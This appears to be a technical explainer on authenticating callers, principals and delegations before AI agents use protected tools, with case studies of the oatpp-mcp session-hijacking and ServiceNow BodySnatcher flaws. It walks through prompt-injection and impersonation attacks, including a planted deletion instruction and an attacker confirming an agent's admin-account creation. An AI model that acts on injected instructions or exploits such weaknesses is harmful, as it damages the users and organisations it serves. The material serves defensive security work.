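# Verifying the principal and the policy before an AI agent uses protected tools

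## What must be known before an agent may use a protected tool

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message or change a file. A tool is protected if an agent needs permission to call it, because the tool reaches private data or affects the world. Computer security has long-standing methods for deciding who may do what, and most of them carry over to agents, but one difficulty is newer. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards for the web, South (2025) points out that a click or a completed form clearly records what a user wanted, whereas an agent has to work out its calls from loosely worded requests, documents, images and forwarded emails. Even when a call is well formed, the software in front of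 the tool therefore has to determine, before anything runs, on whose authority the agent is making the call and which rules apply.

Suppose Ana, who works in a company's finance department, asks the company's assistant to read the third-quarter report and give her the revenue figure. The assistant uses a file tool that can both read and delete files. Ana only wants the report read, but the model might request a deletion because it misunderstood her or because someone planted a line in the report telling its reader to remove old versions. Such a line is a prompt injection, which is text in data that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The guard on the file tool should allow the read and block the deletion, which it can do only if it has information that distinguishes the two requests.

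### Who can be the principal

This request involves five parties. Ana is the user. The assistant is the agent software. The operator is the company's IT department, which configures and runs the assistant. A separate program, the tool server, offers the read and delete functions. It carries them out by calling the file store, a downstream service that the agent reaches only through the tool server.

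The principal is the person, organisation or service on whose authority someone or something acts. The caller is the software that sends the request. When the assistant calls the tool server, the assistant is the caller and Ana is the principal. When the tool server then calls the file store, the tool server becomes the caller, but Ana is still the principal.

The principal is sometimes the agent itself rather than a user. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests asking whether the agent's work serves the company as a whole or the particular person who requested it. An agent that sorts support tickets handles every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it acts for itself. Thakker would give it read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels.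 An agent that changes servers and networks usually works for a particular engineer, so it carries the engineer's identity as well as its own and may do only what both are permitted to do. This is one executive's opinion, but under this rule neither the agent nor the user can gain access through the other.

An agent that acts for itself is a principal only in the sense of access control. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that agents have no legal personhood and that their authority derives from a human or an organisation, which for the ticket agent is the operator. The operator can also be the principal itself, as when the company has an agent delete expired files every night without any employee asking. The tool server is the principal for some of its work too, such as writing its log. It therefore holds its own authority while handling requests from others, which is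 dangerous.

Norm Hardy described the danger in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, although the user had no permission to write there, because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. A tool server whose service account can delete any file in the store is in the same position. If the store checks only that account, anyone who can get a delete request to the server can delete files. Thakker describes a current version of the same fault, in which a proxy attaches credentials to any request an agent makes.

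The principal can also change from one call to the next because, as South observes, an agent may alternate between its own work and work for a user. Identifying the principal is harder when several people share an agent. If Ana and an outside contractor both write to the assistant in one chat channel, the guard must identify which of them prompted a given call, and South found no popular protocol that supports agents with multiple simultaneous users.

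### The parts of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has its own names for some of these parties. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Inside the host, each client handles communication with one server, which provides the tools. In the file-store case, the assistant is the host, its client for the file tool sends the calls, and the tool server is the MCP server. The file store is outside the protocol.

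The client and server exchange messages over one of two transports. With the local transport, the host starts the server as a process on the user's machine and communicates with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text streams that an operating system gives to every program. With the HTTP transport, the server has a network address, and any program that can reach that address can send it a message.

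The choice of transport affects how much there is to verify. A remote server needs evidence about the sender of each request. A local server usually runs under the user's own account on the machine, so it seems clear who is calling. However, in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that an agent with a local user account can impersonate the user and act with all of the user's access. For example, if Ana's account can delete the report, any program running under her account can delete it too.

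MCP's initial design had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to a service without sharing their password. As South explains, MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between client and server. How the server authenticates to the downstream service is a separate matter, and in October 2025 developers often wrote their own solutions for it. An MCP server can therefore check Ana's request correctly and still pass it to the file store under a service account with unrestricted access.

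### What credentials and sessions show

Authentication establishes the identity of the other party in an exchange. Authorization determines whether that party may take a particular action. Through delegation, a principal gives part of its authority to another party, which stays distinguishable from the principal while using that authority. A request made for a user requires authenticating both the agent software and the user.

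The term "agent" is ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configured deployment with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the delegated identity (what someone has authorized the system to do). Of these, workloads have the most mature authentication tools. Under SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, an issuing service checks properties of a process and then gives it a short-lived certificate or signed token. A valid credential shows that the caller is a trusted process. It doesn't guarantee what the process will do next, and it stays valid after a prompt injection.

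Many agents skip delegation and impersonate the user by logging in as them. If an assistant logs in as Ana, the file store records its actions under her name, and nobody can later separate them from her own. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson and three colleagues, provides terms for describing delegation. One party *speaks for* another if a recipient may treat any statement by the first as though the other had made it. The paper treats a communication channel as a principal, so a server needs a reason to accept that a channel speaks for Ana before it acts on requests from that channel. Letting an assistant speak for Ana in everything gives it too much authority, because it could then authorize deletions too. The paper also allows compound principals, such as a workstation acting for a user, so a company can grant "the assistant for Ana" less than it grants Ana.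 A present-day counterpart is the actor claim in a JSON Web Token, a common signed token format. The token identifies the user and, in a separate field, the party acting for that user.

Such tokens are one form of access token, a credential that an authorization server issues and that contains or points to its holder's permissions. Each should have an audience, the one service that ought to accept it. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A valid bearer token therefore shows that an authorization server made a certain grant, but not that the sender is the party that received it. Static API keys, the long random strings that many services accept in place of a login, are weaker still because they usually give access to a whole service rather than to particular functions. NIST says that neither bearer tokens nor static API keys prove identity.

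A sender-constrained token closes part of this gap. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client, here the agent, holds a private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. With every request, the agent sends a new statement, signed with the private key, that names the HTTP method and the address of the call. The receiving server checks the signature against the key named in the token. A thief who has copied only the token fails this check, but someone who controls the agent passes it, because the agent signs whatever it sends. NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, made final in September (NIST, 2026), address copied tokens and leave hijacked agents to other controls.

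A transport session proves much less than any of these. It is state that a server keeps to group the messages of one connection or client, usually under a session ID. Until the July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions, a server could give a client a session ID at the start and expect it back with each later message. A matching ID shows at most that the messages belong together. It does not show who sent the first one, and if somebody has copied the ID, the latest message may come from someone else.

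A website can rely on a session cookie because it first checks the user's password and stores the result under a random value, which the browser returns with each request. The cookie is in effect a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it, and it identifies the user only because of the earlier login. A tool server that issues an ID to every client that connects has no login result to look up. Even if Ana had logged in properly, the session would identify her but would not show whether she had asked for a deletion.

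### Trust establishment as a procedure

No single piece of this evidence is enough, and the order in which a system uses the evidence matters. Trust establishment is the set of steps that verify the caller, the principal and the policy context before a protected tool runs. The policy context is the rules in force for a call and the verified facts needed to apply them, such as the tenant (the customer organisation whose data is involved), the user's role, the task, the resource and the time. The full procedure for one call to the file tool is as follows.

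1. Authenticate the caller. The tool server checks the credential of the software that sent the request and finds that it is the company's assistant.
2. Verify the principal. The server checks evidence from the company's identity provider that the request is for Ana. A field in the request that merely contains her name is no such evidence.
3. Verify the delegation. The server checks that Ana gave the assistant authority, what it covers and whether it is still in force.
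4. Select the policy and its facts. The server finds the rules for Ana's company and department and obtains her current role and the report's classification from systems that maintain them.
5. Decide on this action and this resource. The question is whether the assistant may, for Ana, read this report now.
6. Enforce the answer. The call runs, or it doesn't.
7. Record the caller, the principal, the action, the resource and the answer, refusals included.

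A server must verify the principal before it selects the policy. If it picks the rules by a tenant name in the request before checking whom the request is for, the caller can choose its own rules. In larger systems, a policy decision point decides whether the call may proceed, and an enforcement point intercepts the call and carries out the decision. South adds that the agent also decides what to attempt, and that the decision about what it may do must be made separately, outside the agent.

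Step 5 is a function of what the earlier steps deliver. Write *c* for the caller, *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. Let *D* be the set of action and resource pairs that *p* has delegated to *c* and that are still in force, let *F* be the verified facts, and let *V*(*x*) be true if the server has verified the identity of *x*. Let *R*(*x*, *a*, *r*, *F*) be true if the rules permit *x* to do *a* to *r* given those facts. Then, with Thakker's requirement that both parties have permission:

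allow = *V*(*c*) and *V*(*p*) and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *D* and *R*(*p*, *a*, *r*, *F*) and *R*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *F*)

If the server cannot establish that one of these conditions holds, it treats that condition as false and denies access to the tool. When an agent acts for itself, *c* and *p* are the same and the condition on *D* does not apply, so the operator's rules alone must limit what the agent can do.

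Suppose Ana owns the finance folder and may delete its files, and the assistant may also delete files because other employees use it to clear out old drafts. Ana's request delegated only the authority to read the report.

| Condition | Read report | Delete report |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is the assistant, *V*(*c*) | true | true |
| The principal is Ana, *V*(*p*) | true | true |
| Ana delegated this action on this file, (*a*, *r*) ∈ *D* | true | false |
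| The rules permit Ana, *R*(*p*, *a*, *r*, *F*) | true | true |
| The rules permit the assistant, *R*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *F*) | true | true |
| Answer | allow | deny |

Both identities are genuine in both columns, and both parties could delete the file under other circumstances. A guard that checked only identities and roles would therefore allow the deletion. If the assistant's token instead carried a single broad permission called "files", *D* would also contain the deletion, and every entry in the right-hand column would be true. The report would then be deleted unless a rule in *R* compared the action with the task on record. NIST mentions a remedy for such coarse permissions, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an application request a specific action on a specific object.

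A server that decides from only the session ID *s*, the action *a* and the resource *r* must return the same answer for the same (*s*, *a*, *r*), whoever sent the message. When the contractor in the shared channel asks for the finance report over the connection that Ana opened, *p* has changed and *R*(*p*, *a*, *r*, *F*) is false. But the server does not use *p*, so it gives the contractor the same answer it would give Ana.

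Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They were sceptical of designs that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permissions since. This matters more with agents, because a task may run for hours after Ana's request, past the life of its first token, and in the meantime she may move to another department or withdraw the grant. A check of her role made when the connection opens may be out of date by the fortieth call.

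### Where the inputs come from

Most of the remaining difficulty is in constructing *D*. Some component has to turn the sentence Ana typed into a set of permitted pairs. If the assistant's own model does this after opening the report, the planted line can cause it to add a deletion to *D*, and the check will then approve the deletion it was meant to block. *D* therefore has to be fixed before the agent reads text from elsewhere, or produced by a component that such text cannot influence. Even then, the check blocks only requests outside *D*. A hijacked assistant can still read the report, as Ana authorized, and misreport the revenue figure to her.

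The drawback of a narrow grant made in advance is that nobody can list everything a flexible agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft that NIST released for comment in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) leave open how to set least privilege, the smallest set of permissions that suffices for a job, when an agent's actions are hard to predict at deployment. Having the assistant ask Ana whenever it needs more permissions is probably the right solution for deletions, but it does not scale. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and NIST describes people who click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving, which makes their approval poor evidence of what the principal wanted.

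Many organisations could not supply *c*. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite from another source, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared key works for every agent that holds it, so *V*(*c*) can never be true for the assistant in particular, and the log in step 7 has no name to record.

NIST's position in 2026 is that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. In October it followed this with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles limit an agent to minimal, temporary and revocable access, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges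 that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

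## Two flaws that accepted something else as proof of identity

Every request to a tool server carries some value that the server can use to link it to a client or user. The value proves identity only if nobody else could have supplied it. In 2025 researchers found two products that accepted values a stranger could supply. An MCP server library relied on session IDs that a stranger could learn in advance, and a commercial platform relied on an email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. Both products treated a stranger's requests as if they came from a legitimate user.

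### A memory address as a session ID

Oat++ is an open-source framework for building web applications in C++, and its add-on oatpp-mcp lets developers offer an application's functions as MCP tools. In October 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in the add-on, listed as CVE-2025-6515 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws.

The flaw affects an older form of MCP's HTTP transport that uses server-sent events (SSE). JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that the client opens a connection and keeps it open. The server replies with an address that contains a new session ID, and the client sends each later command to that address as a separate request. The server runs the command and writes the result to the open connection. The session ID therefore determines both which client a command belongs to and where the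 result goes.

oatpp-mcp used the memory address of each session object as the session ID. Sessions open at the same time have different addresses, so the IDs kept clients apart in ordinary use. When a session ends, however, the program frees its memory, and a later session often gets the same address and therefore the same ID. An attacker could open and close sessions to collect IDs that the server might later assign to other clients. If the attacker then sent a command with an ID that now belonged to another client, the server checked only that the session existed and ran the command as that client's. JFrog regards the use of a memory address as a violation of MCP's requirement that session IDs be unique and cryptographically secure.

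The server sent the answer to the victim's open connection, among the answers to the victim's own requests, so the stranger received no data. Anyone who could open a session could call the tools without the victim's ID. The ID let the stranger put chosen content in front of the victim's model, through a server that the victim had reason to trust. JFrog calls this prompt hijacking.

JFrog demonstrated the flaw with a client for Claude, Anthropic's language model, connected to a test server that returned the names of Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, JFrog, acting as the attacker, sent requests under the user's session ID. Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine answer. A developer who followed that recommendation could have installed malicious code. JFrog set up the server itself, so the result shows that a real client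 can be vulnerable but not that anyone attacked a working service. Most clients discard an answer whose number they do not expect, but they usually number messages in sequence, which JFrog considers too predictable to be a good defence.

An attack requires a server that runs oatpp-mcp over HTTP with SSE and an attacker who can reach it over the network. A server that communicates only over stdio is not exposed. JFrog scored the severity at 6.8 out of 10, or medium. The score's components, listed in the copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, show that the attacker needs no account, but the attack is complex and requires some action by the victim. The record rates the possible damage to integrity and availability as high and to confidentiality as none, which fits a flaw that sends every answer to the victim. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), the advisory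 that accompanied the disclosure, listed no mitigation, and the CVE record listed no repaired version.

### Random IDs compared with owner checks

JFrog advises developers to generate session IDs with a cryptographically secure random generator and at least 128 bits of entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a value is, and 128 bits correspond to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, equally likely values. If a server has *N* live sessions and an attacker makes *g* guesses per second, the expected time until a guess succeeds is

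2¹²⁸ / (*N* × *g*) seconds.

With a million live sessions and a billion guesses per second, this comes to roughly 10¹⁶ years. A long ID is not enough by itself. The IDs in oatpp-mcp were 64 bits long, but a stranger who had seen one did not have to guess it.

Randomness gives no protection once somebody has copied the ID, for example from a log or network traffic. The official Python SDK for MCP, a library for building clients and servers, had this problem until 2026. According to *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, the SDK generated random session IDs and could check the bearer token on each request, but it selected the session by its ID alone. If an attacker sent a request with their own valid token and Ana's session ID, the server ran it in Ana's session because it never checked whether the token's holder owned that session.

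With the SSE transport, the answer went to Ana's client, as in oatpp-mcp, but with the newer Streamable HTTP transport it went back to the sender, who could therefore read the result as well as inject commands. OSV rates the flaw 7.1 (high).

GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) describes a related fault in the official Ruby SDK. The SDK kept one response stream per session, and a new connection with the same session ID replaced the old one. Anyone who knew the ID could receive all later tool responses, while the legitimate user received neither responses nor a warning. Version 0.9.2 fixed this. The Python SDK refused a second stream, which protected the existing stream but did not stop a stranger from sending commands.

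An owner check deals with leaked IDs directly. When a client opens a session, the server records the identity that it has verified, and it compares this identity with the sender's on every later request. Write *o*(*s*) for the recorded owner of session *s*, and *q* for the identity that the server has verified for the current request. A server that relies on random IDs accepts a request if *s* exists. A server with an owner check accepts it if

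*s* exists and *q* = *o*(*s*).

An attacker who knows *s* still fails, because the attacker's own token does not make *q* equal to Ana. Version 1.27.2 of the Python SDK introduced this check. If the identities differ, the server returns the same "not found" error as for a nonexistent session, so the error does not reveal that the ID is in use.

How well the check works depends on what *q* contains. In the Python SDK, *q* always includes the identifier of the OAuth client, the application that obtained the token. It includes the token's issuer and subject (the field that identifies the user) only if the token verifier supplies them. Suppose Ana and the outside contractor each log in to the same hosted assistant, which the tool server knows as a single OAuth client. Without a subject, *q* is "assistant" for both, and the contractor passes the check with Ana's session ID. With a subject, the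 server compares "assistant, contractor" with "assistant, Ana" and rejects the request. OSV advises operators of shared clients to make sure the subject is present. A server without authentication has no *q* to compare, so it cannot use an owner check.

The table shows what each repair does on its own.

| Situation | Random session ID | Owner check |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a different verified identity tries to predict an ID | blocks | blocks |
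| Someone with a different verified identity copies an ID from a log | does not block | blocks |
| Someone copies an ID from another user of the same OAuth client, and the tokens do not identify users | does not block | does not block |
| Someone copies an ID, and the server authenticates nobody | does not block | unavailable |
| Someone copies both the ID and the user's bearer token | does not block | does not block |
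| A prompt injection causes the user's own agent to send the request | does not block | does not block |

An owner check is the stronger repair, but random IDs are still useful alongside it. If the server cannot tell two users apart, or authenticates nobody, an unpredictable ID still keeps out anyone who has not obtained a copy. Neither repair shows whether Ana delegated a particular action or whether the company's rules permit it. An owner check shows only that a request comes from the same verified identity that opened the session, so a server that relied on this check alone would still let Ana's hijacked assistant delete the report.

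Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), written for the November 2025 version of the protocol, required unpredictable session IDs, required servers with authorization to verify every incoming request, and forbade using sessions for authentication. It only recommended binding a session to its user. A server could arguably follow all the mandatory rules and still have the Python SDK's flaw, because it could verify the token on each request without checking whether the session belonged to the token's holder. The person who reported the Ruby flaw found that only two of the ten official SDKs, those for C# and Go, bound sessions to users.

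The guidance also suggested implementing the binding by storing session data under a key that combines the user's ID with the session ID. The server takes the user's ID from the verified token, not from a client-supplied field. If several servers share a message queue that uses only session IDs, an attacker can send a message to one server and have another deliver it to the victim. With the combined key, the attacker's message is stored under the attacker's own user ID, so the victim's server does not pick it up. For the version of MCP without sessions, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the same advice about state handles, which are identifiers, such as a basket number, that a tool returns and takes as input on later calls.

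### An email address as a login

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform on which large organisations run help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, discovered CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in ServiceNow's agent products. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher and published its account in January 2026.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside applications such as Slack, so employees can order equipment or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. For each connection, the platform has to authenticate the application and then link the person writing there to a ServiceNow account. In the configuration Costello examined, the platform used a fixed secret to authenticate the application. After linking the person to an account, the chatbot handled the conversation with the linked user's permissions.

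When ServiceNow opened this interface to AI agents, it supplied new connection settings with two flaws. Every customer's installation used the same secret, so having it did not prove which application was calling. The linking step required only an existing user's email address, without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires further proof such as a code from the user's phone. Anyone with the secret could therefore act as an administrator by supplying that administrator's email address.

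AppOmni's summary describes an attacker who needs only an email address, but the attacker also needed the shared secret. That secret works for every customer, so it does little to identify anyone. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow's description does not explain how the impersonation worked, so the details about the email address and the secret depend on AppOmni's account.

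AppOmni considers the impersonation relatively low-risk by itself. An attacker could write to the support staff under an administrator's name and ask for a favour, but the replies went to a fixed address outside the attacker's control. AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found that the chatbot interface could also start an internal workflow that runs them. This worked even if an agent was not deployed to any chat channel, as long as it was active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions.

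At the time, ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent for managing records, which had a tool that could create a record in any database table. User accounts and role assignments are themselves records on this platform. In his demonstration, Costello started without an account, impersonated an administrator, and had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role. He then logged in with that account and had full access to the platform.

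The agent asked for confirmation before each of these changes because ServiceNow had set the tool to run under supervision. But it asked the person in the conversation, Costello, whom the platform mistook for the administrator, so he could confirm the changes himself. Human approval is only as reliable as the system's knowledge of who is approving. When NIST worries about users who click "allow" by reflex, it assumes that the right user is being asked.

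The platform treated *V*(*p*), the formula's condition that it has verified the principal, as true based on an email address. The checks on the later conditions could then work correctly and still allow a call that should have been refused, because the rules permit an administrator to create accounts. Stricter rules for ordinary users would not have prevented this demonstration, but narrower permissions for the agent would have, because the agent had to write to the tables of users and roles. ServiceNow classified the flaw in the CVE record as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which points to the agent's excessive permissions.

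AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30. ServiceNow updated the installations it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install a fixed version. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni and the CVE record agree on these numbers, but the earliest affected version of Now Assist AI Agents is 5.0.24 according to AppOmni and 5.0.26 according to the CVE record.

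According to AppOmni, ServiceNow responded immediately by replacing the secrets and removing the record-management agent. Replacing a secret has the same limitation as making a session ID random. It keeps out people who know only the old value, but someone who steals the new one can impersonate users again if the linking step still accepts an email address as proof of identity. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring MFA when the platform links an outside person to an account, which would have stopped the attack before any agent ran. Like an owner check, MFA requires evidence that the person named in the request can supply and a stranger ordinarily cannot.

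AppOmni also warns that customers' own integrations or agents may have the same weaknesses, and it recommends reviewing new agents before deployment and switching off unused ones. It claims that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far, but it sells a product for protecting ServiceNow agents, which is a reason for caution about that claim. ServiceNow itself has confirmed the impersonation.

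### How much two flaws can show

ServiceNow's flaw has a severity score of 9.3, or critical, compared with 6.8 for the oatpp-mcp flaw. The scores are not directly comparable, because they come from different versions of the scoring system and different assessors. JFrog scored the oatpp-mcp flaw, which it had found, and ServiceNow scored the flaw in its own product. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the page on ServiceNow's flaw in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), gives ServiceNow's score but no independent one. The order is still plausible, because the stranger in the ServiceNow case could direct an agent with an administrator's permissions, not just influence what an agent read, as in the oatpp-mcp case.

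The two cases show that software used by real organisations has accepted something other than a verified identity, and that an agent with powerful tools can turn this mistake into control of a whole system. They do not show how common the mistake is, because security researchers usually publish the flaws they find without saying how many sound products they examined. Estimating its frequency would require a sample of servers chosen without regard to whether anyone had already found them faulty. There is also little evidence of actual harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of either flaw, but it made both assessments within two days of the CVE record's publication, too early to say much about any later attacks.

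## Servers that remember an approval but not who gave it

An attacker needed a session ID to enter another client's session in oatpp-mcp, and an email address and a shared secret to impersonate a ServiceNow user. Some MCP servers require no such information. Once one user has approved access, these servers use that approval to run every later call, no matter who sends it.

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "caller identity confusion" for cases where a server obtains authorization for itself as a whole and does not tie it to the caller that triggers a particular call. They examined 6,137 MCP servers and classified 2,846 (46.4%) as vulnerable.

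### Three ways to handle an approval

A server can treat approval in three ways. A server with no check runs every call it receives. One with a shared approval asks a user once, stores the result and relies on it for all later calls. One with a caller-bound approval records who gave the approval and compares that identity with the caller's on every call. As before, *q* is the identity the server has verified for the current request.

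| Pattern | The server runs a call if |
|---|---|
| No check | the call arrives |
| Shared approval | anyone has approved |
| Caller-bound approval | *q* has approved |

Suppose the company's file tool server runs over HTTP and uses a shared approval.

1. Ana's assistant asks the server to read the third-quarter report. The server has no access to the file store yet, so it sends Ana to the store's login page.
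2. Ana logs in and approves. The file store issues an access token, and the server keeps it in memory along with a note that authorization is complete.
3. The server reads the report with this token and returns it to Ana's assistant.
4. An hour later, the outside contractor's agent opens its own connection to the server and asks for the same report.
5. The server finds the note, skips the login and calls the file store with Ana's token.
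6. The file store checks the token, which is genuine, and returns the report. The server forwards it to the contractor's agent.

The contractor gains Ana's authority at step 5 without seeing her token, copying a session ID or claiming to be her. The file store cannot detect the mistake, because the request looks exactly like one made for Ana, and it will log the request under her name. The server is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but it misuses a user's authority rather than its own. With a caller-bound approval, at step 5 the server would look for an approval from the contractor, find none and send the contractor to the login page. The file store would then apply the contractor's own permissions.

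Huang and colleagues trace the habit to the language model's position between the user and the server. In an ordinary web application, the software the user logs in to sends the user's identity with each request. An MCP server receives requests through a model, often run by another company, that may not retain the user's identity or forward it reliably. Developers therefore ask the user directly once and store the answer, which also lets an agent work without constant interruptions.

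They do not regard this as a flaw in MCP, which allows servers to reuse an authorization but does not specify how far it should extend. For servers on a network, however, the authorization rules published before the July 2026 revision already addressed much of the problem. They required a client to send its token with every HTTP request, even within one session, so a server that followed them had a credential to check on each call. But the rules were optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps them optional in the July revision.

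### How MCPAuthChecker examines a server

A shared approval is harder to find than a missing password check because the code still contains a check. Huang and colleagues built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to determine whether that check applies to the call being made.

MCPAuthChecker first has to find where a tool call starts executing code. An agent calls a tool by sending a `tools/call` message, and the server's code decides which function will handle it. Some developers label these functions in the code, while others assemble the list of tools while the server is running. MCPAuthChecker recognises seven styles of registration. It uses CodeQL, which searches code by its structure, such as which function calls which.

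MCPAuthChecker starts at each handling function and follows the chain of function calls as far as it can resolve them. It also tracks the arguments, so it can tell whether a file name chosen by the agent ends up in a deletion command. It searches each path for sensitive operations, including system commands, file access, network requests and control of physical devices. It then looks for authorization on the same path and records what form the authorization takes, whether it happens at startup or on each call, and whether the result depends on the caller. It has to check each path separately because a server may check permission before one tool deletes a file but let another tool run the same deletion without a check.

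The code alone does not always show whether a tool reuses an earlier approval, because a check may read a stored value that depends on earlier events. In unclear cases, the researchers ran the server on their own machine and sent it test calls through a proxy that handles both local and network servers. If a call reached the resource without a login prompt or a refusal, MCPAuthChecker classified the tool as running under the existing authorization. The procedure they describe does not include a second caller with a different identity, so a successful call shows only that the server did not request authorization again. A sound server would behave the same way if the test call carried a valid token.

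To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the program's output with manual checks of 100 randomly chosen projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript.

| What the program has to detect | Share found, Python | Share found, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Authorization | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
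| Sensitive capabilities | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

The misses in the middle row matter most because when the program overlooks an authorization check, it treats a protected tool as unprotected, which tends to raise the number of servers classified as vulnerable. The published false positive rate for the Python projects also does not match the counts beside it. The program reported 338 tools in those projects, and its hit rate implies that 302 of them were real, which would make the false positive rate nearly 11%. More importantly, each of the three rows measures one component of the program, and none gives the accuracy of its final classification of a server as secure or vulnerable.

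### Results by category and popularity

Huang and colleagues divide the insecure cases into three classes. In AuthNone, the server makes no check. In AuthCache, it checks once, for example at startup, and reuses the stored result for all later calls. In AuthRuntime, it checks while a tool runs, but relies on state in memory or on partial checks that may not apply consistently. The percentages below come from their counts. A server can fall into more than one class, so the class counts add up to more than the total.

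| Category | Insecure | AuthNone | AuthCache | AuthRuntime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 52.0% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 28.2% |
| Data science and AI | 54.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 32.1% |
| API and integration | 54.7% | 18.3% | 4.2% | 39.0% |
| Web scraping and search | 55.0% | 29.4% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 53.4% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 37.2% |
| Databases and storage | 46.9% | 9.2% | 3.6% | 38.3% |
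| Security and testing | 59.7% | 26.9% | 9.2% | 34.5% |
| Analytics and monitoring | 62.2% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 44.4% |
| Cloud and infrastructure | 45.7% | 14.3% | 10.0% | 31.4% |
| Other | 56.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% |
| All | 52.7% | 23.7% | 4.5% | 30.4% |

The total here is 52.7% because the breakdown covers only 5,400 servers. The 46.4% figure divides the same 2,846 vulnerable servers by all 6,137, which counts the other 737 as if they were not vulnerable. If all 737 were vulnerable, the rate would be 58.4%.

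Popular projects did no better. Huang and colleagues use the number of stars that users give a project on GitHub, where most open-source developers publish code, as a rough sign of its maturity. Of the projects with up to 50 stars, 51.9% were insecure, compared with 65.2% of those with more than 1,000. The second group has only 66 servers, too few to show that popular servers are worse. The researchers conclude that the weakness is systemic and not confined to one category or to immature projects, and the narrow spread of the rates supports this conclusion.

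Two of their more detailed interpretations are less convincing. They take the small number of vulnerable analytics servers as a sign of more cautious design, but the sample has only about 90 analytics servers, and the share that is vulnerable is higher than in any other category. They also find that vulnerable servers cluster among a few prolific developers. But about a third of the servers from the three most prolific developers were vulnerable, which is below the overall rate, so those developers stand out mainly because they publish so many servers.

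### What the headline figure measures

The 46.4% figure combines faults of very different severity. The pattern in Ana's case, one stored approval that serves everybody, corresponds most closely to AuthCache, the smallest class, with 242 servers. AuthRuntime is the largest, with 1,639, and its definition is the loosest, because it covers checks that *may* fail to apply. If every vulnerable server belongs to at least one class, then between 1,325 and 1,567 of the 2,846, about half, are counted only because of AuthRuntime. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization, but AuthCache and AuthRuntime together cover at most 35% of the servers in the breakdown.

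A missing check is not always a fault. A tool that looks up public web pages has little reason to check who is calling, even though network requests are on the list of sensitive operations. As one would expect, AuthNone is most common in web scraping and search and least common in databases and storage, where the data is more likely to be private.

The larger problem is that the researchers analysed code, which often does not determine who can reach a server. Their threat model requires that a legitimate user has already authorized the server and that the attacker can send it calls remotely. Many servers do not meet the second requirement. With the stdio transport, only the host writes to the server's input. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) therefore places a stdio server within the same trust boundary as its host, and treats an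 HTTP server as a network service that needs the same protections as any web application.

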